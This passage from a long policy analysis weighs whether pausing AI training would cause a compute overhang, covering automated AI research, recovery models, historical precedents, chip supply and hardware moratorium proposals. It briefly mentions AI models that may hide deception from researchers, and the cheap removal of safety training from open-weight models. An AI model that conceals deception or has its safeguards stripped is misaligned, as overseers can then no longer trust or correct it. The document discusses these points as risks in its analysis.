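| 25% | 1.3× | 2.1× |
| 50% | 2× | 5.9× |
| 75% | 4× | 35× |
| 90% | 10× | 370× |

Real gains would be smaller, because chips are limited and the formula ignores experiments. But the limit rises steeply as AI takes over the last human tasks. METR finds that the length of tasks AI models can complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research that still needs people, though the data are consistent with anything from 30% to 73%. On the central estimate, delaying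 a pause by little more than four months could raise the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 80%, and the limit from about 6× to about 60×.

Some plausible triggers for a pause would make this worse, because they are designed to be met when AI is already speeding up research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind, which is met when progress is twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research and AI is a plausible cause. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

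Developers may also be late to recognise that their models have crossed a capability threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

A pause could come earlier, while AI was still mediocre at scientific research, if companies automated enough routine office work to cause a political backlash, or if a serious accident frightened governments. Alarm could also lead to restrictions broader than a training cap. OpenAI's September pause covered the use of its most capable models with tools, which would have stopped most automated research with them.

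### What would hold AI researchers back

The most common reply to the worry about automated research is that AI systems doing research would run out of compute for experiments, since the chips running them couldn't be used to test their ideas. Companies put most of their development compute into work other than final training runs, which suggests that they found experiments very valuable even when people supplied nearly all the ideas.

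A low cap would ease this shortage for some research. Whitfill and Wu's alternative model counts experiments relative to the size of the largest runs. If the law cuts the largest run to a hundredth of its old size, the same research chips can run 100 times as many full-size experiments. AI researchers would then have plenty of compute to find methods that work under the cap. But they could not legally test scale-dependent improvements that help only above the cap, however many chips they had. If all training were halted, they could only work on theory, write code and prepare data.

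Some useful work, such as finding the faster calculation methods on Peter Barnett's list, needs few experiments, and AI is already good at that kind of work. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes an AI system that improved a program for graphics chips by more than 15% over the best human version. The experts who had set the problem found its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

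AI agents also run out of ideas sooner than people do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a July 2026 METR study of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars of compute. One of the deeper discoveries people made in the contest, a training method called Muon, cut training time by 21% on its own.

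If newer models have the same limit, extra copies will add little once they have found the easy improvements. Better models may exceed that limit, but under a low cap the AIs doing the research would stay roughly as good as they were when the pause began. This reply is therefore much stronger for a pause that starts soon than for one that starts when AI can already make discoveries like Muon.

Supporters of a pause reply that the same systems could do safety research. Plan A, the proposal for a slowly rising ceiling described earlier, depends on this. A training cap also interferes less with safety research than with capabilities research, because researchers can study how existing models misbehave without training anything above the cap.

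AI may nonetheless speed up safety research less than algorithmic research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts the largest gains where results are easy to check. Researchers can measure whether a new method reduces training time, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has stopped deceiving people or has only learned to hide the deception. Researchers would also have to trust work done by the systems whose honesty they were investigating.

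Suppose AI doubles the pace of safety research and triples the pace of algorithmic research. A two-year pause would then produce four years' worth of safety research and six years' worth of algorithmic progress at the old pace. At a threefold efficiency gain per year, this progress would make training 729 times more efficient. If the cap on training compute were a tenth of the old maximum, only a tenfold gain could add to the overhang. The remaining 73-fold gain would reach users before the pause ended, so the larger danger is that capabilities would keep rising quickly under the cap. Governments would have to lower it repeatedly to prevent that, and each reduction would delay more of the gain until they lifted the cap.

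## Would capabilities catch up after a pause, and would that be worse than no pause?

The jumps calculated so far assume that developers recover everything they missed. After a three-year halt to all training, for example, a 59-fold jump in effective compute would put them where they would have been without the halt. But they might recover only part of what they missed, or none of it. Even a full recovery would do harm only if the time safety researchers lost with strong systems was worth more than the time they gained with weak ones.

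### Two models of recovery

In an AI Impacts analysis of overhang, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two simple models. In the first, developers return to AI's underlying path of progress once the pause ends. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a pause of *t* years leaves AI *t* years behind. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie between the two, but doesn't know where. If developers recovered half of the missed progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the 59-fold jump would shrink to about 7.7-fold.

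The two models also differ on what happens if a leading company pauses alone. In the first, the company returns to its old path and keeps its lead, while in the second its lead shrinks by the length of the pause. So a critic can't consistently argue both that a company would lose its lead for good by pausing and that it would jump back to its old path afterward.

Stein-Perlman suggests choosing between the models by imagining that someone had carried out a training run as large as GPT-4's in 2018. If the result would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute is almost all that matters, and developers could catch up as fast as they could assemble chips. If it would have been much worse, developers also need what they learn as they scale up. It probably would have been much worse, since even the Kaplan scaling rule of 2020 would have wasted most of the compute in a run of 10^25 FLOP. But the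 Chinchilla experiments that corrected the rule were small enough to be allowed under most proposed caps.

Some lessons probably do require large runs. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the developer did one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, though by an unknown amount. Better AI systems also speed up further progress by generating useful data and attracting talented researchers, in addition to the revenue and research help mentioned earlier. A pause would weaken these feedback loops, which makes a full recovery less likely. Another feedback loop slows progress, because frightening capabilities can lead governments or companies to hold back.

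Construction time also limits how fast developers could recover. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that xAI built its Colossus cluster of over 100,000 H100 chips in 122 days, but that one to two years is more typical. A data centre about ten times as large, with perhaps a million chips, takes one to three years, and Meta's planned Hyperion cluster will take four or five. If companies kept building during the pause to serve their customers, they could start a record-breaking training run soon after it ended. If they stopped, they could not return to the pre-pause trend in training compute for years, whatever their budgets.

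### A search for historical precedents

A good precedent would be a technology that an outside cause held back while its most important input kept improving. Stein-Perlman doubted that one existed, and in 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, searched for one.

Heninger searched several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and production over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of discontinuous progress has 21 case studies, most of which show record performance over time. Heninger looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. A case counted only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery.

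Only the land speed record came close to returning to its earlier trend. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to more urgent work. Drivers set a new record in 1947 but made no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. A jet-powered car took the record for the first time in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. Progress then stopped again, with speeds still slightly below the 1920 to 1940 trend.

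The jet cars show that progress can come in a sudden burst when people start using an input that has already improved. But few people were trying to break the record, and even the most expensive cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. Heninger thinks that if the record had mattered more, someone would have fitted a jet engine sooner and progress would have been smoother. That reasoning doesn't apply to a legal cap on AI training, because companies could not use the new chips early, however much they wanted to, and would be ready to use them on the day the cap was lifted.

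Of the technologies in the search, optical fibre best fits the expected pattern of a pause followed by rapid growth back to the trend, but its pause had a technical cause. Each generation of fibre improved slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached its limits, a pattern known as an S-curve. Moving to the next generation usually took one major change, but moving from the third to the fourth required three at once, so it took longer and brought a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators also went through three S-curves between 1930 and 2010, as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. These pauses happened because the next step was hard, so they don't show what happens when a government forbids a step that engineers already know how to take.

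Prohibition is more like a pause in form, because the United States banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933. Meanwhile, American industry became much more efficient and other countries kept making alcohol, so production could have become suddenly cheaper once the ban ended. Heninger found no comparable cost figures from before and after Prohibition. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which suggests that prices did not collapse, but the Depression and changed habits could also explain the drop in drinking.

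Heninger's last example is nuclear power, which was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Its supporters argue that looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s, but none of them predicts a return to the old trend, which would make plants about a million times cheaper. That trend comes from only four years of data, and Heninger concedes that it would probably not have lasted. A commenter on the study expects a partial recovery. Engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built, but the industry has lost much of its workforce and manufacturing capacity, so the commenter expects growth to start slowly and speed up later.

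### Why precedents are rare

Heninger offers three explanations for the lack of cases. First, governments seldom lift a ban completely. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it usually still exists, and the industry that opposes it has less money and influence than before. When a ban does end, stricter rules than before often replace it, as happened with recombinant DNA. Second, new technologies depend on hype. A ban leads investors and students to look elsewhere, and although money can return quickly, people who have changed careers may not. Third, an input to the banned technology may stop improving when it loses a major customer. Record-breaking cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, whereas AI accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips.

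Heninger concludes from this that overhang is a plausible danger but not the default outcome. AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one, if governments lifted the pause at all.

The first explanation also weakens the study as evidence. If bans seldom end completely, history contains few cases that could have shown a jump, and the lack of observed jumps is better evidence about politics than about technology. Heninger cites research on policies that narrowly won state referendums. About 40% were still in force a century later, but most of the other 60% had ended within a few decades. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* adds that technologies people decided against deploying are hard to study, so historians probably underestimate how often people make that choice. Performance databases are especially likely to miss these technologies,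 because those that were never built have no performance to record.

Critics also object that AI depends on compute more heavily than most technologies depend on any single input. One notes that deep learning researchers have often broken records soon after a hardware upgrade by trying algorithms that the new chips made practical. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the similar example of the World Wide Web, which spread very quickly because many homes and offices already had computers, many of them connected to modems or networks. No ban had held the Web back, and the example concerns adoption, not performance. Still, it shows how fast a technology can grow when only one ingredient is missing, as might be the case after a pause if AI developers lacked only permission to train.

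### Warships after the naval treaties

One commenter on Heninger's study offered the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 as a counter-example. It largely stopped the great powers from building battleships, and the treaty system lasted until 1936. Aircraft improved throughout that time. According to the commenter, the United States had seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier when the war began, and by 1945 its carrier strength was about eight times as great, counting each escort carrier as 30% of a large one. The US navy's total tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

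Heninger found figures for many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval history blogger then persuaded Heninger not to trust the figures. They mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, contain errors in some well-known dates, and seem to be off by a factor of ten in places. No dataset for the period appears to be accurate to within a factor of two.

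Better data might not have helped, because tonnage mostly reflects the share of its income a country spends on its navy. The United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and another commenter doubts it would have had more than 30 large ones by 1945 without the war, even with no treaties. The example is therefore little evidence that stored-up technology causes a jump, but it does show how fast spending can rise when a crisis ends an arms agreement. If an AI pause collapsed in a confrontation between great powers, a similar surge could follow, and developers might then move ahead of their pre-pause trend instead of only returning to it.

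### Do the inputs recover together?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in 2023 and later published on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two claims that critics often conflate: that overhang makes a pause less helpful than it looks, and that overhang makes a pause worse than no pause. The essay argues that the second claim needs more evidence, because it is true only if a side effect of the pause outweighs its main effect, delay.

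Its main argument is that a pause would reduce demand for the chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure that developers need to move the frontier. The infrastructure includes teams of very skilled people working on the same problem and software for managing huge training runs. Companies would invest less in research and equipment, and fewer people would enter the field. After the pause, some of the recovery would have to happen in sequence. A company can't learn to operate a cluster before building it, or use the lessons of one large run to plan the next until the first has finished. If it waited until the pause ended to order a very large data centre, construction would take one to three years before it could begin either step.

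*Against “argument from overhang risk”* concedes that a sharp rise in capabilities would be less surprising if the pause held back only one input while the others kept growing. Critics in the comments expect this to happen. One argues that a cap on the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place, because existing models are already valuable and companies would keep buying chips and improving algorithms. Newer companies would also have time to learn what the leaders know, so more competitors would be ready to race when the cap was lifted. Another commenter doubts that people would avoid the field unless the pause lasted five years or more and the whole world expected it to continue.

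A third critic estimates that the jump after three years would be about 32,000-fold, with hardware improving 64-fold, algorithms improving another 64-fold and spending doubling each year. The hardware figure assumes three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, based on how much better one gaming chip ran AI models than its predecessor. The price-performance trend used earlier gives only 2.2-fold for hardware, and under a cap at the old maximum the algorithmic gains don't add to the jump. With both corrections, the estimate falls to about 18-fold.

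The essay's author replied that the critic had assumed chipmakers and investors would carry on as if there were no pause. The author sees the 2023 chip shortage as a sign that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, while critics blame physical limits on construction and Nvidia's near-monopoly.

Much of this dispute comes from people imagining different pauses. A ban on all AI research would hold back the most progress, but would also disperse the people and money needed to catch up afterward. A cap at the frontier would keep the industry healthy, but would hold back much less progress. Capabilities would probably jump most after a cap far below the frontier that still let companies sell access to their existing models, because much of the software progress would go unused while the chips, revenue and staff needed to exploit it kept growing.

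### Total time and late-stage time

Suppose developers do catch up. To see whether the pause did harm, imagine that dangerous AI is four steps of progress away and that each step normally takes a year. The last two steps make up the critical window described earlier, when safety research is most productive. Without a pause, dangerous AI arrives at the end of year 4, and researchers have two years in the critical window.

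Now suppose that governments pause AI for three years before the first step. If progress then runs at four steps a year, dangerous AI still arrives at the end of year 4, but researchers have only half a year on the last two steps, so they lose a year and a half of the best time. If progress resumes at its normal speed, dangerous AI arrives at the end of year 7, three years later than without the pause, and researchers still have two years on the last two steps.

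Between these extremes, the answer depends on how much more researchers can achieve in a late year than in an early one. Let an early year, or a year of the pause itself, produce one unit of safety research, and let a year on the last two steps produce *w* units. Without a pause, researchers produce 2 + 2*w* units. With a pause followed by progress at *s* steps a year, they produce 3 + 2/*s* + 2*w*/*s*. For speeds above one step a year, the pause does net harm if:

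***w* > (*s* + 2) / (2*s* − 2)**

| Steps a year after the pause | Dangerous AI arrives after | Time on the last two steps | The pause does harm if a late year is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (full catch-up) | 4 years | 6 months | 1 early year |
| 3 | 4 years 4 months | 8 months | 1.25 early years |
| 2 | 5 years | 1 year | 2 early years |
| 1.5 | 5 years 8 months | 1 year 4 months | 3.5 early years |
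| 1 (normal speed) | 7 years | 2 years | The pause never does harm |

If developers catch up fully, the pause does harm whenever a late year is worth more than an early one. But nobody can be sure in advance how fast developers will recover. If there is a 50% chance of full catch-up and a 50% chance of normal speed, the pause does harm on average only if a late year is worth more than three early ones. If the chance of full catch-up is 25%, a late year has to be worth more than seven.

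### How much more is late time worth?

There are good reasons to think late years are worth more. Nora Belrose points out in *AI pause will likely backfire* that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and worked on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Stein-Perlman adds that people understand the risks better near the end, and that governments may be more willing to act.

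*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) builds a similar assumption into a formal model. In the model, safety research proceeds at a moderate pace until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Researchers can then test the system and use it to help them, so progress is very rapid for weeks or months, stays fast for about a year, and then slows. For a wide range of assumptions, the best policy is to wait a few months or years after AGI exists before deploying it widely. In some scenarios it is worth reaching AGI sooner so that this productive period starts earlier. However, the burst of progress is assumed rather than measured. The model also counts only the interests of people alive today, which favours short pauses because many of them would die during a long delay.

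The simple comparison above may overstate the benefit of a pause, because researchers who study the same models for three years will probably learn less in the third year than in the first. If a year of the pause is worth only half an ordinary early year, and progress afterwards runs at two steps a year, the pause does harm even if late years are no more valuable than early ones.

It may also be too harsh in another respect. As *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out, many people who value late time most also expect it to be short, perhaps a couple of years. Catch-up growth can't remove more late time than there would have been without a pause. If AI research were already so automated that the last two steps would take six months in total without a pause, even an instant jump could remove only those six months. For the pause to shorten a two-year late period by much, developers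 would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most, which the essay calls unlikely.

The argument against pausing also assumes that some of what researchers learn from systems just below the danger level still holds above it. If alignment methods that work on the last safe system fail on the next one, the years just before the danger level are worth less for research than they seem. If methods transfer well even from much weaker systems, earlier years are valuable too. Late years are therefore worth many times more than early ones only if methods transfer across one or two steps of progress but not across three or four.

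Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, and Bostrom both list overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, partly because society would not have adapted to weaker AI first.

### What would make a pause worse than none?

An early pause does net harm through overhang only if several conditions all hold. The limit has to end suddenly, rather than being phased out slowly or replaced by new rules. Developers have to recover most of the missed progress in much less time than the late period would otherwise have lasted. Late time has to be worth several times as much as early time, unless full catch-up is almost certain. Finally, without the pause, AI would have to become dangerous only after the date the pause was due to end. If it would have become dangerous sooner, the pause has already delayed the danger, however fast developers catch up afterwards.

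Each of these conditions is plausible. A cap well below the frontier could preserve the inputs needed for a fast recovery, and a crisis could end the cap suddenly. But the critics' argument requires all of the conditions to hold at once, and there is no reason in the historical record to treat full catch-up as the normal result of a ban.

The timing of the pause also matters, and governments have some control over it. In the example, suppose they wait until developers have completed the third step, then hold AI at that level for three years. Researchers spend the pause studying systems one step from danger. Even if the fourth step then takes only three months, researchers will have had four and a quarter years of late time, compared with two years without a pause. Waiting is risky because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, and a government that aims for the third step might pause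 too late. Pausing early also has a political risk, since Bostrom warns that people might conclude the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, prefers to think of limits that apply again at each new level of capability, rather than a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. Developers could move to the next level only when they had met its safety standard. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition of countries could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute, and thinks the first years of delay would be the most valuable for alignment research. Carlsmith also expects algorithmic progress to slow, but not enough to keep the compute limits from having to tighten.

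## Would hardware keep improving during a pause, and would pausing it too prevent the overhang?

Chipmakers can still improve their chips and sell more of them under a training cap. In the three-year example, hardware accounted for the whole jump after a cap at the old maximum. The jump was 2.2-fold if developers spent the same amount each year on their largest runs, and 69-fold if potential training compute kept growing 4.1× a year. Most of that difference comes from higher spending, so better chips, more chips and higher spending need to be considered separately.

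### Better chips, more chips and more money

Nora Belrose's figure of a 2.5-year doubling time for price-performance still fits the trend since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Progress was faster from 2023 to 2025, when computing power per dollar grew about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculated this by dividing the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them.

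Price-performance improved unevenly, rising only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A one-year pause could therefore add almost nothing to the hardware overhang or double it, depending on whether the pause coincided with a switch to a new chip generation.

Chips have also become faster by using less precise numbers, with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 32, and there is little room left to go lower. Epoch AI's measure adjusts for precision, so the 49% trend excludes those gains and could continue without them.

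Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. It also reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, each year's new chips will have about 1.5 times the computing capacity of all earlier chips combined.

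Spending has grown faster than price-performance. Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has risen about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts the 2025 total at nearly half a trillion dollars. If the trend continues, the total will reach $770 billion in 2026. That is close to the three-quarters of a trillion dollars that the five companies expect to spend on AI data centres by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

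Spending growth of 1.7× a year multiplied by price-performance growth of 1.49× gives 2.5×, which matches the growth in new capacity. Multiplying capacity growth by price-performance growth therefore counts the better chips twice.

The five companies can't keep funding this spending from their own income. Their operating cash flow has risen only about 23% a year, and Epoch AI projected that capital spending would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. By June they had already raised $255 billion from investors, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. A pause that frightened investors could quickly slow chip purchases, even if it didn't restrict chipmaking.

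Leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the industry's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is rising 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year, according to Epoch AI. Developers can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of its chips, which can't continue forever but could last through a short pause.

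The table applies these growth rates to the largest run a developer could afford during a three-year cap at the old maximum.

| What keeps growing during the pause | Growth per year | Jump after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, at its long-run rate | 1.3× | 2.2-fold |
| Price-performance, at its 2023–2025 rate | 1.49× | 3.3-fold |
| The same, with spending rising 23% a year | 1.8× | 6.2-fold |
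| The same, with spending rising 70% a year | 2.5× | 16-fold |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 35-fold |
| Potential training compute, as in the earlier high case | 4.1× | 69-fold |

If companies can still sell AI products during the pause, a 6- to 16-fold jump seems more likely than either extreme. That is roughly 9 to 13 months of progress at the ordinary pace of 12.3× a year.

### Would chipmakers carry on regardless?

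Belrose expected hardware to keep improving during a pause because so many people outside AI need graphics chips. Jeffrey Heninger, in a study of historical precedents, raised the possibility that chips would stop improving if AI developers stopped buying them.

Nvidia's accounts support Heninger's view of who buys the chips. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue from data centres, or about 93%. The remaining $8.2 billion came from what the company calls edge computing, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's securities filing. That is less than the company's operating expenses of $9.2 billion. Some data-centre customers use their chips for science or engineering, but Nvidia could hardly develop new chips at its present pace without the revenue from AI.

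Some parts of the supply chain depend on AI much less than others. An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with stacks of very fast memory called high-bandwidth memory. A process called advanced packaging joins them. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Makers of phones and other products bought most of the remaining logic dies.

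So Belrose is probably right about the transistors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, would still have reason to shrink transistors for its other customers. Progress in fast memory and packaging would slow much more without demand from AI, and those were the parts in shortest supply in 2025. AI's share of logic dies has probably risen since then, because sales of AI chips have kept growing.

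A cap on large training runs would remove only a small part of AI companies' demand for chips. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute isn't used by the top laboratories. Companies could still buy chips to serve customers, run experiments and train smaller models. Belrose's conclusion therefore holds for a training cap, though demand from other industries is no longer the main reason. The conclusion is much weaker for a pause that also restricts the use of existing models, or that convinces investors better models aren't coming.

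Chips already ordered would keep arriving for a while. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Its gross margin implies that the products it sold that quarter cost about $29 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 quarters of supply at that rate. They would last less time if sales kept growing, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter. Nvidia could also try to renegotiate the commitments, but even if people lost interest in AI, the existing orders would take time to run out.

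Nvidia has already begun shipping Vera Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell chips. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion of revenue in its first quarter. A training pause that began now would start as buyers were moving to the new generation, the stage at which price-performance rose fastest in the last transition.

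### Three ways to pause hardware

Since a training cap would leave the chip industry running, some people who worry about overhang want to stop hardware directly.

The most developed proposal is *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), by Itay Knaan Harpaz, a software executive. Governments would halt the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres that train models. They would enforce the halt through agreements with chip factories and export controls on the machines the factories use. Existing chips would keep running, so current services and safety research could continue.

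Knaan Harpaz's main reason for limiting chips is that models with openly published weights trail the frontier by three to 15 months. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can cheaply remove the model's safety training. Researchers did this to a version of Llama 3 in under an hour for less than $2.50. On this view, safety work at the leading companies gains a few months to a couple of years before an unprotected model becomes equally capable, and the only lasting remedy is to limit the chips available to everyone.

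A more drastic proposal is to dismantle the supply chain. Governments would close the factories that make advanced AI chips, compensate their owners, and buy back the chips already in use, perhaps paying more than the market price for undeclared ones. They might also have to watch people who had worked in the industry so that nobody rebuilt it in secret. Supporters argue that consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently. But the same factories also make chips for phones, so closing them outright would do far more damage than supporters suggest.

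The third approach is to stop building data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on their construction, and the rush to build them across the United States has met strong local resistance. Local refusals alone would not amount to a moratorium, because a company turned away by one town can build in another.

| Proposal | Chip design | Chip production | Installation of new chips | Existing chips |
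|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Continues | Continues | Continues in existing buildings and other countries | Keep running |
| Halt to AI chip production | Continues | Stops | Continues until stocks run out | Keep running |
| Dismantling the supply chain | Stops | Stops | Stops | Governments buy them back |

A data-centre moratorium would do the least to prevent an overhang, even if every country joined. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, so owners could increase their capacity at that rate on the same power supply by replacing the chips in existing buildings. After three years, they would have about 2.7 times as much. Companies could also stockpile chips that didn't fit in those buildings. When the moratorium ended, they would still need a year or more to build large new sites, but they would already have the chips to fill them.

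A production halt prevents that stockpile but lets designers keep working. If they improved their designs at the recent rate for three years, the first chips made after the halt would deliver about 3.3 times as much computation per dollar as the last ones made before it. The gain would probably be smaller, because chipmakers learn from manufacturing and would have lost most of the revenue that pays for design.

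Governments could also aim the halt more narrowly than Knaan Harpaz suggests. AI uses nearly all high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so stopping both would mainly affect AI chips and leave phone chip production alone. Designers would then have a reason to build AI chips with ordinary memory. Those chips would perform worse but might escape the ban, so the rules would also need to limit total performance.

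### Why factories are easier to watch than research

A hardware pause would need inspectors in far fewer places than a ban on research. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Each machine weighs about 165 tons and, according to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, costs about $200 million. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for mirrors and lenses. Only three companies make most high-bandwidth memory. A new chip factory costs $10 billion to $20 billion and takes years to build.

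An algorithm can be a few pages of text. Researchers can develop it on ordinary computers, send it anywhere and hide copies from inspectors. PauseAI concedes that governments would find software harder to control than hardware. It has more confidence in chokepoints in the chip supply chain, such as ASML, and in chips that report their location or need a licence to run.

Knaan Harpaz argues that a data centre is easy to hide while a chip factory is not, but this is true only of modest clusters, not of the largest data centres. Smuggling is a better reason to start at the factory, because governments can lose track of many chips once they leave it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute.

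The chokepoints also don't cover all chip production. Huawei makes its AI chips through a separate Chinese supply chain, which accounted for about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, produces fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines, although many of the chips are defective. A halt enforced through ASML and TSMC would stop nearly all production for American companies but leave much of China's running.

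The United States would start such a pause well ahead, since it had about five times as much AI compute as China in mid-2025. If American capacity stopped growing and China's grew at the worldwide rate of 3.3× a year, China would catch up in about 16 months. It would probably take longer, because China would lose the foreign chips it now buys or smuggles. But the US lead would still eventually disappear unless China joined the pause.

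Knaan Harpaz thinks China might join because its chips are two to three generations behind, and a mutual freeze would stop the gap from growing. China also values political control, which uncontrollable AI would threaten. But Harpaz admits that China might refuse, and that the alternative could then be confrontation, possibly including military force. That is a very large risk for a policy whose other main advantage is that it is easy to verify.

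### How much delay would a hardware pause buy?

The AI Futures Model forecasts AI progress by simulating how compute and research labour drive it. In early 2026, one of its developers used it to estimate what would happen if the compute available for training and experiments stopped growing.

With the settings used, AI would fully automate coding in 2030 and become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, about 16 months later. The developer then froze compute at two different dates.

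| When compute stops growing | Coding fully automated | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Starting two years later cuts the delay in automating coding from nine years to one, because research effort in the model grows more from extra experiment compute than from extra labour. Experiment compute has been growing about 3× a year and the number of researchers about 2×, and the model's developer expects these rates to slow to 2× and 1.5× by 2030. In the model, ten times as much experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5. Growth in compute therefore raises research effort 1.3- to 1.55-fold a year, compared with 1.1- to 1.2-fold for growth in labour.

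On a logarithmic scale, compute supplies about 70% of the yearly growth in research effort, and a freeze removes that part. Researchers keep the compute they already have, so the loss starts near zero and grows with each year that they go without new chips. If compute normally raises research effort 1.4-fold a year, effort is 71% of what it would have been without the freeze after one year, 36% after three years and 19% after five.

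In the 2029 case, full automation of coding is only about 14 months away when the freeze begins, so that loss has little time to build up. Developers also keep everything they installed in 2027 and 2028, which would leave them with four to nine times as much experiment compute as they would have under a freeze at the start of 2027. In the 2027 case, full automation is more than three years away, and the slower progress delays it further, which gives the loss even more time to build up.

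Software and growth in training compute each normally contribute roughly half of AI progress. In the 2027 freeze, compute growth stops completely and software progress falls by about half on average over the first 12 years. This leaves about a quarter of the usual progress, so progress towards automated coding becomes about four times slower. The rates in the earlier three-year example give a similar answer. Software progress of 3× a year supplies 44% of ordinary progress, and halving it leaves 22%.

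The later freeze barely delays the automation of coding, but it stretches the next stage from 1.3 years to about four, so superintelligence arrives in about 2035 instead of 2031. The extra time comes when AI is already very capable, which is when many alignment researchers expect to learn the most. This gives a hardware pause an advantage over an early training pause that ends in a jump, because the jump would shorten that late period.

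A model produced these dates from one forecaster's settings and from interviews and surveys about how much compute helps research. The developer used an unreleased version that left out AI's contribution to chip design. Including that contribution would lengthen the delay if AI would otherwise have sped up the chip industry. In the same discussion, someone else guessed that stopping all production of processors would make the time to very powerful AI only 1.3 to 3 times as long.

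The calculation also predates METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If full automation of coding is now closer than 2030, a freeze on any given date will gain less time than the calculation suggests. A freeze at the start of 2027 is also unrealistic, because that date is less than a month away and no government is ready to impose one.

### What the chips already installed could do

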